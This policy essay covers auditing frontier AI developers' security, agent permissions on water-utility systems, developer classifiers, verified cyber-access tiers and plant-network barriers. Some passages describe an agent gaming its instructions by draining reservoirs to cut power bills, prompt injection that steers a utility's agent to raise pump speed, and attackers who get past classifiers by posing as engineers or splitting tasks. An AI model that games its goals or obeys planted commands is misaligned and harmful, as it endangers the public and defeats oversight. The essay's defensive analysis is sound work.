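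Auditors' conflicts of interest could be worse in AI than in ordinary accounting because there are only about five frontier developers, and an auditor that offended one could lose a fifth of its possible market. Many of the people qualified to do the audits may also have worked for these companies, or may hope to.

Accreditation deals with part of this problem. In RAND's certification model, a committee would set standards of expertise and conduct for auditors and review them periodically. A public registry of auditors, such as California's, can help people find out who does this work, but neither accreditation nor a registry changes who pays the auditors.

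A better remedy is for developers to pay a fee to the regulator, which then chooses and pays the auditor. The NRC already recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates. The regulator could also rotate auditors every few years and bar any firm from auditing security that it helped design. In several of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, auditors also act as advisers. Their advice helps companies improve, but a firm that recommended a control will be slow to report that it doesn't work.

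Companies may object that they would lose control over who sees their secrets. They could reasonably be allowed to reject an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as one who also works for a competitor, as long as the regulator decides whether the conflict is real.

### Too few people to do the checking

An auditor of SL4 security needs to understand AI training, network security and the methods of foreign spies. Learning those methods often requires a security clearance. Clearances are normally open only to US citizens and can take a long time because the agency that handles them has a backlog. Government test teams are also short of people. Mitch and colleagues report that these teams have trouble keeping staff and face high demand from the military, and CISA's team shrank in early 2025.

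Annual testing would require fairly few teams, however. If a thorough test takes eight months, one team would need 40 months to test five developers, so testing each of them every year would take four teams. Congress could pay for those teams through the fees on developers, and the cost would be trivial compared with what the companies spend on computing.

Not every auditor needs a security clearance. Cleared officials could give auditors an unclassified summary of how a state's hackers operate, with the sources removed. The government could also run background checks on auditors without granting formal clearances, as the RAND team proposes for developers' staff. This might allow skilled foreign nationals to take part, though it would need new legal authority.

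As an interim step, the team suggests joint exercises in which government testers attack while the company's defenders watch. These need less trust than a secret test and would give both sides experience. They are a poor substitute for an audit, because defenders who know an attack is coming will be more alert than usual.

### Security details that have to stay secret

A useful audit report describes exactly how to break into the company's systems. If it becomes public before the company fixes the flaws, it helps attackers, but if only the company and the regulator can read it, the public has to trust them both.

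Collecting such reports in one place is also risky. In January 2024 hackers broke into the CISA system that held chemical sites' vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA found no evidence that they had copied the files. But a similar system for AI would describe the security weaknesses of every frontier developer, and states that want the developers' model weights would want to read it.

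The regulator should keep detailed plans and test results on an isolated network, or leave them with the developer and inspect them there. It could publish a short result for each developer, giving the security level that auditors checked, the date, whether the developer passed, and any serious failure once the developer has fixed it. The RAND team's consortium would similarly keep a public register of certified models.

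Other developers can learn from failures without knowing whose they were. In 2023 the NSA and CISA published the ten most common security mistakes their teams had found in large organisations. But because there are only about five developers, readers might guess which company an anonymous example came from, so the regulator would have to describe the flaws in general terms.

### Passing an audit without being secure

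Companies can satisfy every item on a compliance checklist and still be easy to break into. The card payment industry requires automated scans for security flaws, but independent tests found some scanners missed publicly known flaws. As a result, some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat compliance as box-ticking and assume finishing the list makes them secure.

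The RAND team mainly proposes outcome-based requirements, checked by test attacks. For instance, testers might try to steal a dummy file from the enclave that holds a model's weights, and the company would pass only if it stopped the attempt or noticed it in time. Test results are harder to fake than paperwork, but a failed attack proves only that one team didn't succeed with the methods it tried.

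The regulator should test the auditors too. It could build a practice network with known flaws and see which auditors find them, much as the researchers did with the card industry's scanners. An auditor that missed too many would lose its accreditation. The results would also help developers who want to find their own weaknesses choose an auditor.

If a control breaks at a random point in the year, a yearly audit finds it six months later on average. Automatic checks can shorten this delay for simple controls, such as whether a machine runs only signed programs. For other controls, the regulator can make unannounced visits and require a new assessment after any major change, such as a new data centre or a much more capable model.

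## What agents may do on critical infrastructure

A law that barred agents from critical infrastructure without further detail would be hard for an operator to apply. A water utility's payroll software and its chlorine pumps both belong to the water sector, but a mistake with the pumps can make a town ill rather than just delay someone's wages. Staff need to know which systems the restriction covers, what an agent may do on each, whose agents it applies to and what conditions those agents must meet. They also need a definition of an agent that excludes the automation the plant already runs on.

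### Agents and ordinary automation

Water plants have been largely automated for decades. A controller starts a pump when the water in a tank falls below a set level and stops it when the tank is full. Engineers write these instructions in advance, often in ladder logic, a programming language that looks like a diagram of electrical relays. The same readings always produce the same response, so engineers can test the logic before the plant depends on it.

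A ban on "software that acts without human approval" would cover this controller. A ban that borrowed the definition of AI in US law might cover it too, because that definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. In their December 2025 guidance on operational technology (OT), CISA and ASD's ACSC describe ladder logic as a form of AI that doesn't use machine learning, but they avoid the problem by aiming the guidance mainly at machine learning, language models and agents.

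Predictive models fall between ladder logic and autonomous agents. They learn from data, so they can be wrong in ways that ladder logic can't, but each produces only one narrow kind of output, such as the likely date of a pump failure. Some modern controllers run small predictive models to spot faults or keep a process in a safe state.

A language-model agent chooses each step as it goes, from a very wide range of options. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same readings may lead to different actions. Engineers can't test every case in advance, which is the main reason to treat agents differently from a tank controller.

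A workable definition of an agent would cover software in which a language model, or a similar general-purpose model, chooses actions and can carry them out through tools. Ladder logic that an engineer drafts with a model, then reviews, tests and installs, is ordinary automation because the model plays no part once the plant is running. The definition would cover an agent that adjusts a fixed controller's target level, because the agent is changing what the plant does. Predictive models that set equipment directly should have their own limits, separate from a ban on agents.

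### Which systems

The numbered levels in the December 2025 guidance follow the Purdue model. Pumps are at level 0, controllers at level 1, the control-room screens for each process at level 2, systems for the whole site, such as the historian (a database of past readings), at level 3, and office systems at levels 4 and 5. The lower the level, the fewer people and machines there are to stop a mistake before it affects the water.

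A rule about agents can reduce these levels to office IT, monitoring, and control, but it needs a separate category for the safety shutdown system. This system uses separate sensors and logic to stop a process that leaves its safe range, for instance by closing the chlorine feed after a leak. It is useful because it still works when the control system is wrong. If an agent could change both systems, a single error or hijacking could cause the danger and disable the response.

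The operator should classify each system by what it can change, because its position on the network diagram can be misleading. Billing software is at level 4, but if it can close a customer's supply valve remotely, an agent with full access to billing can cut off a household's water. The operator should therefore classify the valve function as a control function, separately from the rest of the billing system.

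### Which actions

An agent can read data, advise staff, make a change that a person has approved, or make a change on its own. The most important line is between advising and making changes, especially in operational technology (OT), where restoring a backup can't undo a physical change.

Many older controllers also accept commands from any machine that can reach them, without requiring a password. A connection that the utility sets up for reading data may therefore carry commands too. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to a separate copy and the AI system has no lasting connection back in. An agent that works from the copy has no way to move a valve, even if it is wrong or under an attacker's control.

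Letting an agent read data has its own risks. The agencies warn that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information stay useful to attackers for years. An agent that looks for worn pumps needs vibration readings but not a map of the plant's network, so read permission should specify which data the agent can read, not just which system.

An agent's bad advice can do harm if staff follow it. Language models sometimes invent plausible facts, and the agencies conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Frequent false alarms distract operators, and people who rely on good advice may lose the skills they need when the system fails. Staff should therefore check advice against something the agent didn't produce, such as a second sensor or the sound of the pump.

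Approval protects the plant only if the operator has time to think about each change. An agent that proposes 60 changes in an eight-hour shift gives the operator eight minutes to review each one, assuming the operator does nothing else. Each approval should cover one exact change and expire quickly, because an increase in flow that was sensible at nine o'clock may be dangerous by eleven.

If an agent makes changes on its own, problems can escalate before operators notice. An agent may also follow its instructions in a way nobody wanted, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls specification gaming. Suppose a water utility tells an agent to cut its electricity bill. The agent could let the reservoirs run nearly dry each afternoon and refill them at night, when power is cheap. The bill would fall, but the fire brigade could run out of water if a fire broke out before the reservoirs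 were refilled.

### Whose agent

The operator's own agents are the simplest case, because the operator chooses their permissions and can withdraw them.

A utility may acquire a supplier's agent inside equipment it bought for another reason. CISA and its partners report that some OT devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They advise operators to demand details of these features in the contract, ask whether the product can run without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and keep control over switching the AI on and off. A binding rule should go a little further and require suppliers to deliver such features switched off, because a small utility with no security specialist is unlikely to find them all itself.

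Suppliers that serve several utilities also create a risk that no single utility can assess alone. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's account of recent US electricity audits, describes outside companies that controlled several generators' plants from one place. Each generator had rated its own systems as low impact, but together the plants met the criteria for medium impact, which carries stricter duties. The same could happen with agents. If one supplier's agent could adjust pumps at 30 utilities with 10,000 customers each, a single bad update could affect 300,000 customers. The rule should therefore be based on the total that one supplier's agents can control across all utilities.

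Some outsiders' agents belong to attackers, who won't obey a permission table, so the restriction can only require the operator to keep those agents out. But customers will increasingly send agents to pay bills or report leaks, and a utility can handle these fairly easily by giving them the same access as any visitor to its public website.

### Which conditions

Even a permitted action should depend on conditions, the first of which is testing. CISA and its partners would test a system first on equipment built for that purpose, then on realistic copies of the plant, and only then in live operation. A utility could then let the agent give advice for some months while operators compare it with their own decisions.

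If an agent makes 300 independent recommendations in these trials and none is dangerous, its true rate of dangerous recommendations could still plausibly be as high as 1%, because the upper end of the 95% confidence range is about 3 divided by the number of recommendations. At ten decisions a day, a 1% rate would mean about one dangerous decision every ten days. Three hundred safe recommendations may be enough for an agent that advises an attentive engineer, but they are far too few for one that acts alone.

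The operator also has to keep testing the agent, because the supplier may replace the model. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the baseline, the record of settings and software versions that US electricity companies keep to track changes. After an update, an agent with write access should lose that access until it passes its tests again. For an agent that only reads a copy of the data, a notice from the supplier is probably enough.

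A second condition is the separate identity and protected log that every agent should have.

The third is reversibility, which in a physical plant is a matter of timing. A change is reversible in practice if

time to notice + time to correct < time until harm

An agent's permission to make reversible changes should lapse whenever the plant is in an unusual state. Suppose treated water normally spends six hours in a reservoir before it reaches customers. If staff check the water every hour and need 30 minutes to correct a fault, they can fix a bad change by the agent within an hour and a half, before the affected water reaches anyone. If they bypass the reservoir for cleaning, the water may arrive in 40 minutes, so the same change no longer counts as reversible.

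Finally, the plant must be able to run without the agent. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Allied agencies warned in October that attackers can use up an organisation's token quota and lock out its staff. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that infrastructure operators should keep manual fallbacks ready for this reason. Operators forget how to run equipment they never touch, so a written procedure isn't enough. Regular shifts without the agent would keep them in practice and show whether the fallback works.

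### An illustration: one water utility

The table applies these choices to an imaginary utility that serves 50,000 people from a single treatment plant. It doesn't reproduce any existing rule. The permissions apply to the utility's agents and its suppliers' agents, provided they meet the conditions above.

| System | Read | Advise | Change with approval | Change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Office IT** (email, billing, repair bookings) | Yes, but only the records a task needs, because they contain customers' details | Yes; staff have time to check | Yes, including refunds; staff can correct a mistake later | Small jobs such as booking a repair visit; no payments or disconnections, which can hurt people at once |
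| **Monitoring** (stored plant readings and alarms) | Yes, from a copy outside the plant network, so that a hijacked agent has no way in | Yes; staff can check a warning against a second sensor | Report layouts only; staff need the original readings and alarms intact | No; a changed alarm setting could hide a fault |
| **Pump schedule** | Yes, from the copy; a direct link could carry commands | Yes; the operator enters the schedule | After a long trial, within fixed reservoir levels; stored water gives staff time to step in | No; it would save too little time to justify the risk |
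| **Chlorine dose** | Yes, from the copy, for the same reason | Only to point out odd readings; staff might trust an invented dose | No; working out the dose is itself a safety check | No; unsafe water could reach customers before anyone notices |
| **Safety shutdown** | Current status only, from the copy; design details would help an attacker | No; in an emergency staff follow the written procedure | No; a hurried operator might approve switching off the protection | No; nothing would be left to stop a bad command |

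The utility loses little by letting the agent suggest a pump schedule but not control the pumps. If a better schedule moves 1,000 kilowatt-hours of pumping a day from a price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour to 12 cents, it saves $80 a day, or about $29,000 a year. An operator can enter the suggested schedule in five minutes each morning. That takes about 30 hours a year and costs around $1,500 at $50 an hour, so the utility keeps about 95% of the savings.

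When seconds matter, as in balancing an electricity grid, a person can't type commands fast enough. But a language model is rarely the right tool either. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, and fixed automation already makes many of the rapid adjustments this work requires.

Other sectors would need their own tables. In a hospital, the equivalent of the chlorine pump might be a prescription or an infusion pump, and in a bank it might be the payment system. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA official, writes in HSToday that Amazon expanded a health agent to more than 200 million Prime members and gave it authority to interpret laboratory results, manage appointments and support prescriptions. A sensible rule would treat those three functions differently, since a wrong prescription can do far more harm than a wrong appointment.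 Ewbank wants the federal agency responsible for each sector to have the power and money to set such standards. She would also require the operators with the most at stake to assess how likely an attacker is to compromise their agents and how much harm would follow.

### The guidance and rules that exist

Much of the table follows advice that governments have already published. CISA and its partners say operators should limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and the predictive maintenance system they give as an example has read-only access to plant data. The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 covers agents in general, and the Australian Signals Directorate's summary (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents in steps and confine them to low-risk tasks. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that in October the US National Security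 Agency advised operators of OT in military and national security settings to keep verifying users and devices even inside the network.

Water utilities are not required to follow this advice, and it leaves some hard decisions to the reader. For example, "limit active control" could mean allowing an agent one approved pump schedule or a hundred. To make the guidance binding, a regulator would have to fill in a table much like the one above.

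**The US electricity grid.** Companies that run the high-voltage grid must already follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can enforce. The standards govern who has access to important systems and how companies manage changes. They apply whether or not a system uses AI, and they don't ban agents.

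FERC staff addressed AI directly in October 2026, in a report on their audits of several grid companies. According to Ampyx Cyber, they found AI tools increasingly embedded in the networks that the standards cover. The companies generally controlled these tools but differed in how they managed the tools' access. FERC staff examined this under CIP-004, a standard on staff training and access. Its requirements suit an employee who joins, gets a pass and later leaves, but are less clear for a tool whose abilities can change overnight. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* asks which updates to a tool should reopen the decision to give it access. The standards should specify this, and the distinction between read and write access would be a reasonable place to start.

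Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) says companies may find it hard to meet CIP's rules on access, changes and security testing with models that suppliers update often or that run with little human oversight. The existing standards may therefore discourage the riskiest uses without mentioning them. But companies can't easily tell in advance what an auditor will accept, so cautious companies may avoid harmless uses too. As of August, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, although Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry.

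In November, FERC issued its first compliance guidance on AI, which concerns energy trading. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) explains that a company remains responsible for market manipulation even if an AI system directed the trades. FERC also advises companies to test and audit AI trading strategies regularly. The guidance does not cover agents that operate substations.

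NERC has so far taken part in a voluntary initiative. In August EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, announced SAFERai.power, which will produce a risk framework with levels of autonomy and tiers of use, similar to the table's systems-and-actions approach. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC among the founding members, along with large utilities, Microsoft and NVIDIA. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, spoke of understanding AI's benefits and reducing its risks but announced no limits. If the framework is good, NERC could put parts of it into a mandatory standard. But NERC itself should decide the limits on autonomy, because some of the initiative's members sell the technology.

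The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, design for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

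The Act defines safety components narrowly. Its introductory text describes them as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An agent that ran the pumps might fall outside that description, although its failure could be more dangerous. The Act also sets no general limit on autonomy. A provider that met all the duties could sell a system that changes the chlorine dose by itself, as long as a person could oversee it and step in.

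**Congress.** Senator Mark Warner's Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, introduced in June 2026, would require CISA to update the security plans for all 16 US infrastructure sectors within nine months, and then every two years. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (2026) says some of these plans are more than a decade old. CISA would also assess each sector's exposure to threats such as AI-assisted attacks and weaknesses in AI supply chains. The summary of the bill mentions no limits on agents, and the plans would not bind operators. They would still be a good place to publish a permission table for each sector, which Congress or a regulator could later make binding.

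### The case for defensive agents

The best argument against a ban is that infrastructure operators are already under attack from agents. On 30 November CISA published an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, ready-made software in which language-model agents carry out stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency has responded to numerous incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers use familiar techniques against familiar flaws, but they work faster and reach more targets.

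People struggle to respond as fast as attackers move. A report by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, cited by HSToday, found that attackers in 2025 needed less than 30 minutes on average to move from their first foothold into the rest of a network. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a system offline can take an hour.

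Small operators also lack the staff to find and fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urges governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities capable defensive AI, authorised tests and hands-on support. OpenAI sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in this proposal, but few people would dispute its description of the problem.

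The evidence that AI helps defenders is encouraging, but most of it concerns finding problems. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*, the US Department of Energy says a project with Sandia National Laboratories cut the time needed to prepare energy-system data from about two months to a few hours, and detected and located cyber threats with 95% accuracy. The team plans to begin exploring language models over the coming year, to write clearer impact assessments. The result supports using AI to monitor a network, but isn't evidence for letting agents change one.

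An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive when attacks are rare. The article doesn't explain how the team measured it, but suppose the system catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal events. If a utility's network has 10,000 events a day and one of them is an attack, the system will produce about 500 false alarms for each real one. That may still help an analyst who can sort alarms by seriousness, but an agent that shut something down at every alarm would do far more damage than the attacker.

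In MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), Rob Karas describes how his team of testers at CISA asked an AI system to take apart a web application. It ran commands on the application's computer, and three testers with 60 years of combined experience couldn't work out how. A tool that good could find flaws that a small utility would never discover, but the utility can't confidently fix a flaw that nobody understands. Karas concluded that officials need accountability and auditing for such systems.

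Roth argues for "defensive minimalism" more than for additional software. An organisation following it removes every connection, feature and supplier link that people don't need for their work. CISA's advice starts similarly, with fewer systems on the internet, prompt updates and stronger logins. Under defensive minimalism, a defensive agent needs justification too, because it holds credentials and gives an attacker another target. Still, a utility with one IT employee needs help with the basics, and an agent that lists forgotten accounts and missing updates could do much of that work without controlling any pumps.

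### Designing the exemption

An exemption for cybersecurity agents should depend on what the agent can change. Exempting every agent "used for cybersecurity" would be too broad, because a security agent that can disconnect a pump controller is as dangerous to the water supply as a scheduling agent that can do the same. The EU has nearly adopted this broad exemption, since the AI Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

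Finding flaws would need the least restriction. An agent could examine office systems directly, with the operator's permission. For OT, it would work on copies of software and settings or on spare equipment, because a scan that is harmless to an office computer can crash an old controller. Sandia is developing simulated energy systems for evaluating AI, and these could serve as a shared test site for utilities without spare equipment.

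For repairs, the agent could install routine updates on office computers by itself, provided staff could reverse them. On plant systems, it would prepare the update and a list of tests, and engineers would install the update during planned maintenance. This is slower than letting the agent install it, but plant updates already wait for engineers to test them, and the agent would still shorten the preparation.

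The hard case is an attack in progress, when waiting an hour for approval may be too long. Here the rule could allow an agent to act alone from a short list of emergency steps that the operator has approved in advance:

- suspend a remote-access account
- block an outside address
- disconnect the office network from the plant network

Each step the agent may take removes access, and none starts, stops or adjusts equipment. The operator would first have to show in a drill that the plant runs safely after each step, because an attacker who learned what triggers the agent could set it off deliberately. The agent should also need two independent signs of an attack before it acts, because a single detector can produce many false alarms. Staff on duty would get an immediate alert and could reverse the step.

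A regulator could offer this exemption to any operator that registers the agent and reports each emergency action. The regulator would review the list of permitted steps every year. Small utilities would need a ready-made version, perhaps from a state agency or a shared security service, because the paperwork would otherwise exclude the operators who need the most help. That provider would have access to many utilities, so the rule on adding up one supplier's control should also apply to it.

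### A total ban and no ban

A total ban on agents would probably fail. Staff would keep using them on their own laptops without telling anyone, and the utility would lose the inventory and logs that make agents safer. Suppliers are building AI into industrial equipment, so an operator might be unable to buy a new controller without breaking the law. Utilities would also have to defend themselves without agents against attackers who still use them. And they could no longer learn how agents behave and where they fail in low-risk work such as repair bookings.

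Under a total ban, nobody would have to draw fine lines, and suppliers would have no table of permissions to lobby to widen. Those are fair reasons to restrict agents in control and safety shutdown, where the illustration allows almost nothing, but poor reasons to forbid an agent to sort a utility's email.

Without limits, the danger would come from many small decisions. A utility might first use an agent only for advice, find it reliable, and then let it enter the pump schedule to save five minutes a day. After a few years without problems, the utility might not replace an operator who retires. By then nobody on the night shift would know how to run the plant by hand, so the manual fallback would no longer work. Each step would look reasonable to the manager who took it, and competition or tight budgets would push other utilities to do the same.

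Many operators would also end up using the same few models. Mistakes at separate utilities have mostly been independent, so a town with a failed plant could borrow staff and tankers from its neighbours. If 200 utilities let one supplier's agent change their controls, a faulty update or a successful prompt injection could hit all of them on the same day, and they would be unable to help each other. Individual utilities have little incentive to consider that shared risk when they decide whether to give an agent write access, which is a good reason for a binding limit.

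## Enforcing the access limits

A permission table restricts only the agents of utilities that follow it. A separate control has to block commands from attackers' agents, and from agents that exceed their instructions, before the commands reach the equipment.

Suppose an attacker tells an agent to speed up the chlorine pump at the imaginary utility. The agent's software passes the task to a model, which runs on a developer's or a host's computers. The model returns commands, which the software sends over the internet to the utility. If a correctly formatted command reaches the pump's controller, the pump speeds up. The developer, the host and the utility can each try to stop the command, but they have very different information to base that decision on.

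### What the developer can block

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and use classifiers to block exchanges that look like attacks. Anthropic has published a list of what the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should block. They should always block attempts to sabotage power, water, transport or medical devices, so an undisguised request to speed up somebody else's chlorine pump should fail. Anthropic rates security tests of industrial control systems as high-risk and blocks them too, until it can better ensure that only legitimate testers have access. Requests for help with reading logs or installing updates should get through.

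A disguised request is harder to catch because the developer can read the conversation but can't inspect the plant or confirm who owns it. An attacker can claim to be the plant's engineer, or split the job into steps that each look harmless.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how much depends on the user's account. When asked for a working attack on a published software flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 declines, while the version for approved defenders writes it. That version declines when asked to try the attack on a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for specialist testers, builds the tool and tries it on a local test service. The published exchange doesn't include a step to check who owns the address, so the main safeguard is the decision about who gets the account.

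The developer has even less evidence to work with when the utility's own agent goes wrong. If planted instructions lead that agent to raise the pump speed, the request comes from a genuine customer and looks like normal plant work. The classifiers are designed to detect hacking rather than bad pump settings.

Anthropic's list includes no error rates. The company says it widened the "safety margin" for Fable 5, which means that the classifiers block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may also flag legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI concedes in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without severely affecting defenders.

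In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers for a different danger, mainly chemical and biological weapons, using 10,000 artificial attempts to get around them. About 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers, and refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. At that success rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.956⁵⁰). The developer therefore has to notice the failed attempts, close the account, and make it hard for the same person to open another.

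A law could require developers to publish their rates of misses and false alarms, as measured by an outside tester on a common set of requests. False alarms matter too, because a utility under attack may need the model's help within minutes.

### Stronger functions for verified customers

Defenders and attackers often make the same requests, so OpenAI and Anthropic relax some restrictions for verified customers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026, and OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

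| Tier | Who can join | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; multifactor authentication |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools | Evidence of testing experience; staff background checks |
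| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models | Identity check and a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests; specialised cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

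Both programmes keep some limits. Anthropic prohibits physical damage at all tiers, and OpenAI forbids work on systems the customer has no permission to test. The attacker in the example would have to lie about both their identity and the target.

The companies still depend partly on customers' promises. Anthropic asks organisations to state that they have the required security controls. In-house testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A dishonest customer could give both assurances falsely, although Anthropic keeps records of what members do and can remove them.

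Stolen accounts are another weakness, because a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Both companies have tightened their logins. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to obtain a physical security key. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their programs' keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys.

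Small utilities may get less from these programmes than large ones. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most infrastructure operators and aims to answer applications within two days. But Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and a utility with one IT employee would probably struggle to qualify for Daybreak Red.

OpenAI's April plan would reach small operators through intermediaries, such as security companies and programmes that CISA supports, according to TechInformed. This is sensible, but an intermediary with remote access to many utilities is an attractive target. TechInformed cites a report by the security company Guardz, in which abuse of remote-management tools accounted for 26% of the threats detected on customers' machines. Guardz sells protection against such threats, and its customers may not be typical. Anthropic limits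 the danger by approving managed services in which only the security company's staff prompt the model, and they review the results.

Both programmes are voluntary, and the companies can change them at any time. A law could set minimum checks for the most dangerous functions, so that an attacker rejected by one developer couldn't get the same help from a less careful competitor.

### Customer checks by hosts

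An attacker may rent a model from a hosting company instead of its developer. The host knows who pays, which internet addresses the customer uses and how much computing they buy. It may not have the conversations, because it agrees in some business contracts not to keep them.

Anthropic has extended its checks to several cloud companies that host Claude. Customers who use Claude through these companies must link their cloud account to an Anthropic account and prove that they administer it. On Google's agent platform, they must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model. Amazon Bedrock customers must wait for new safeguards before they can join.

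Anthropic can insist on this because hosts need its permission to run Claude. Nobody has that power over hosts of open-weight models, so only a law could make all hosts check their customers. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security blogger Helton compares Anthropic's checks with US banks' duty to verify customers before opening accounts. He notes that banks can't escape liability through "willful blindness". The comparison is useful, but banks mainly face penalties for failing to check customers and report suspicious activity, rather than for every crime a customer commits. A law on hosts would likewise have to define what counts as suspicious.

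The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. The rule would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training powerful models. The Biden administration left office without completing it.

A lighter rule would restrict only large-scale anonymous use. Students and hobbyists could keep small accounts without showing identification, while anyone running many agents at once would have to prove who they were. If each unverified account could run at most 20 agents, an operation the size of the 700-agent attack on Hugging Face would need 35 accounts. The host could then look for accounts that share payment details or targets. The rule would do little against a single agent, which may be enough to attack one pump.

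### Signed agents on the web

A website often can't tell whether a visitor is a person or an agent, or which company's agent it is, because software can claim to be almost anything. Signed identification gives honest agents a way to prove where they come from:

1. The company that runs the agent publishes a cryptographic key at a known web address.
2. The agent's software signs parts of each request, such as the site's address and an expiry time, with a matching secret key.
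3. The website fetches the published key, checks the signature and decides what to let the agent do.

The signature method became an internet standard in 2024. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes such standards, set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to adapt the method for agents. The group's design was still a draft at the start of 2026, but some companies were already using it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, checked signatures for its customers.

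With a valid signature, the utility can verify which company's agent is visiting and that nobody has altered the signed parts of the request, but not which customer sent the agent or why. A hostile agent can leave out the signature and pass for an ordinary browser, so the utility can use signatures to let known agents pay bills but can't assume that unsigned visitors are human. The system also covers only web traffic, while pump controllers generally use industrial protocols without such signatures.

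### The utility's own barriers

The command has reached the utility. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies including CISA, describes barriers that could still stop the command.

Every connection should start from inside the plant network, so that an outside agent has nothing to connect to. An engineer or supplier who needs access goes through a gateway in a buffer zone between the plant and other networks. The gateway checks the person's login and relays the connection, which staff can open only when there is work to do. If a supplier needs two hours of access a month, the connection is closed more than 99% of the time.

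**One-way links.** A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data flow in only one direction, for example with a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. The plant can send readings out through it, but an agent that takes over the office network can't send anything back or reverse the flow by changing a setting. Some organisations add a second diode to allow traffic in the other direction. The NCSC advises against this when only software checks what comes in.

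Each device inside the plant should refuse all traffic except what engineers have put on an approved list. A sensor, for example, might be allowed to contact only its own controller. Without such limits, a contractor who connects to service one pump, or an agent on the contractor's laptop, may be able to reach every device on the network.

**Command filters.** Some firewalls can inspect industrial messages and distinguish commands that read a value from commands that change it. The utility can use one to let the monitoring system read the pump's speed but not set it. If the messages are encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt them first. Where changes are permitted, it can block unsafe ones only if engineers give it fixed limits, such as a maximum speed.

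**Confirmation at the device.** The most dangerous changes could require an employee to press a button or turn a key on the controller itself, which a remote agent can't do. The controller's own display should show the change, because the agent may describe it wrongly. This protection fails if staff leave the key in the position that allows changes, as they reportedly had at a Saudi petrochemical plant where intruders reprogrammed a safety system in 2017.

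The utility can also install a dosing pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine even at full speed, so no command can cause an overdose.

The choice between hardware and software barriers matters more as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. An attacker with a similar model might find a flaw in the gateway's software, but would find much less to exploit in a data diode or an undersized pump.

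Suppliers can undo these barriers by selling equipment with connections the utility doesn't know about. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to demand a list of the software in each product and to ask where any AI model runs. Suppliers should also have to warn customers if they find the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. A small water utility usually can't insist on such terms the way a large electricity company can. State purchasing agencies could negotiate one contract for many utilities, or a law could put the duties directly on suppliers.

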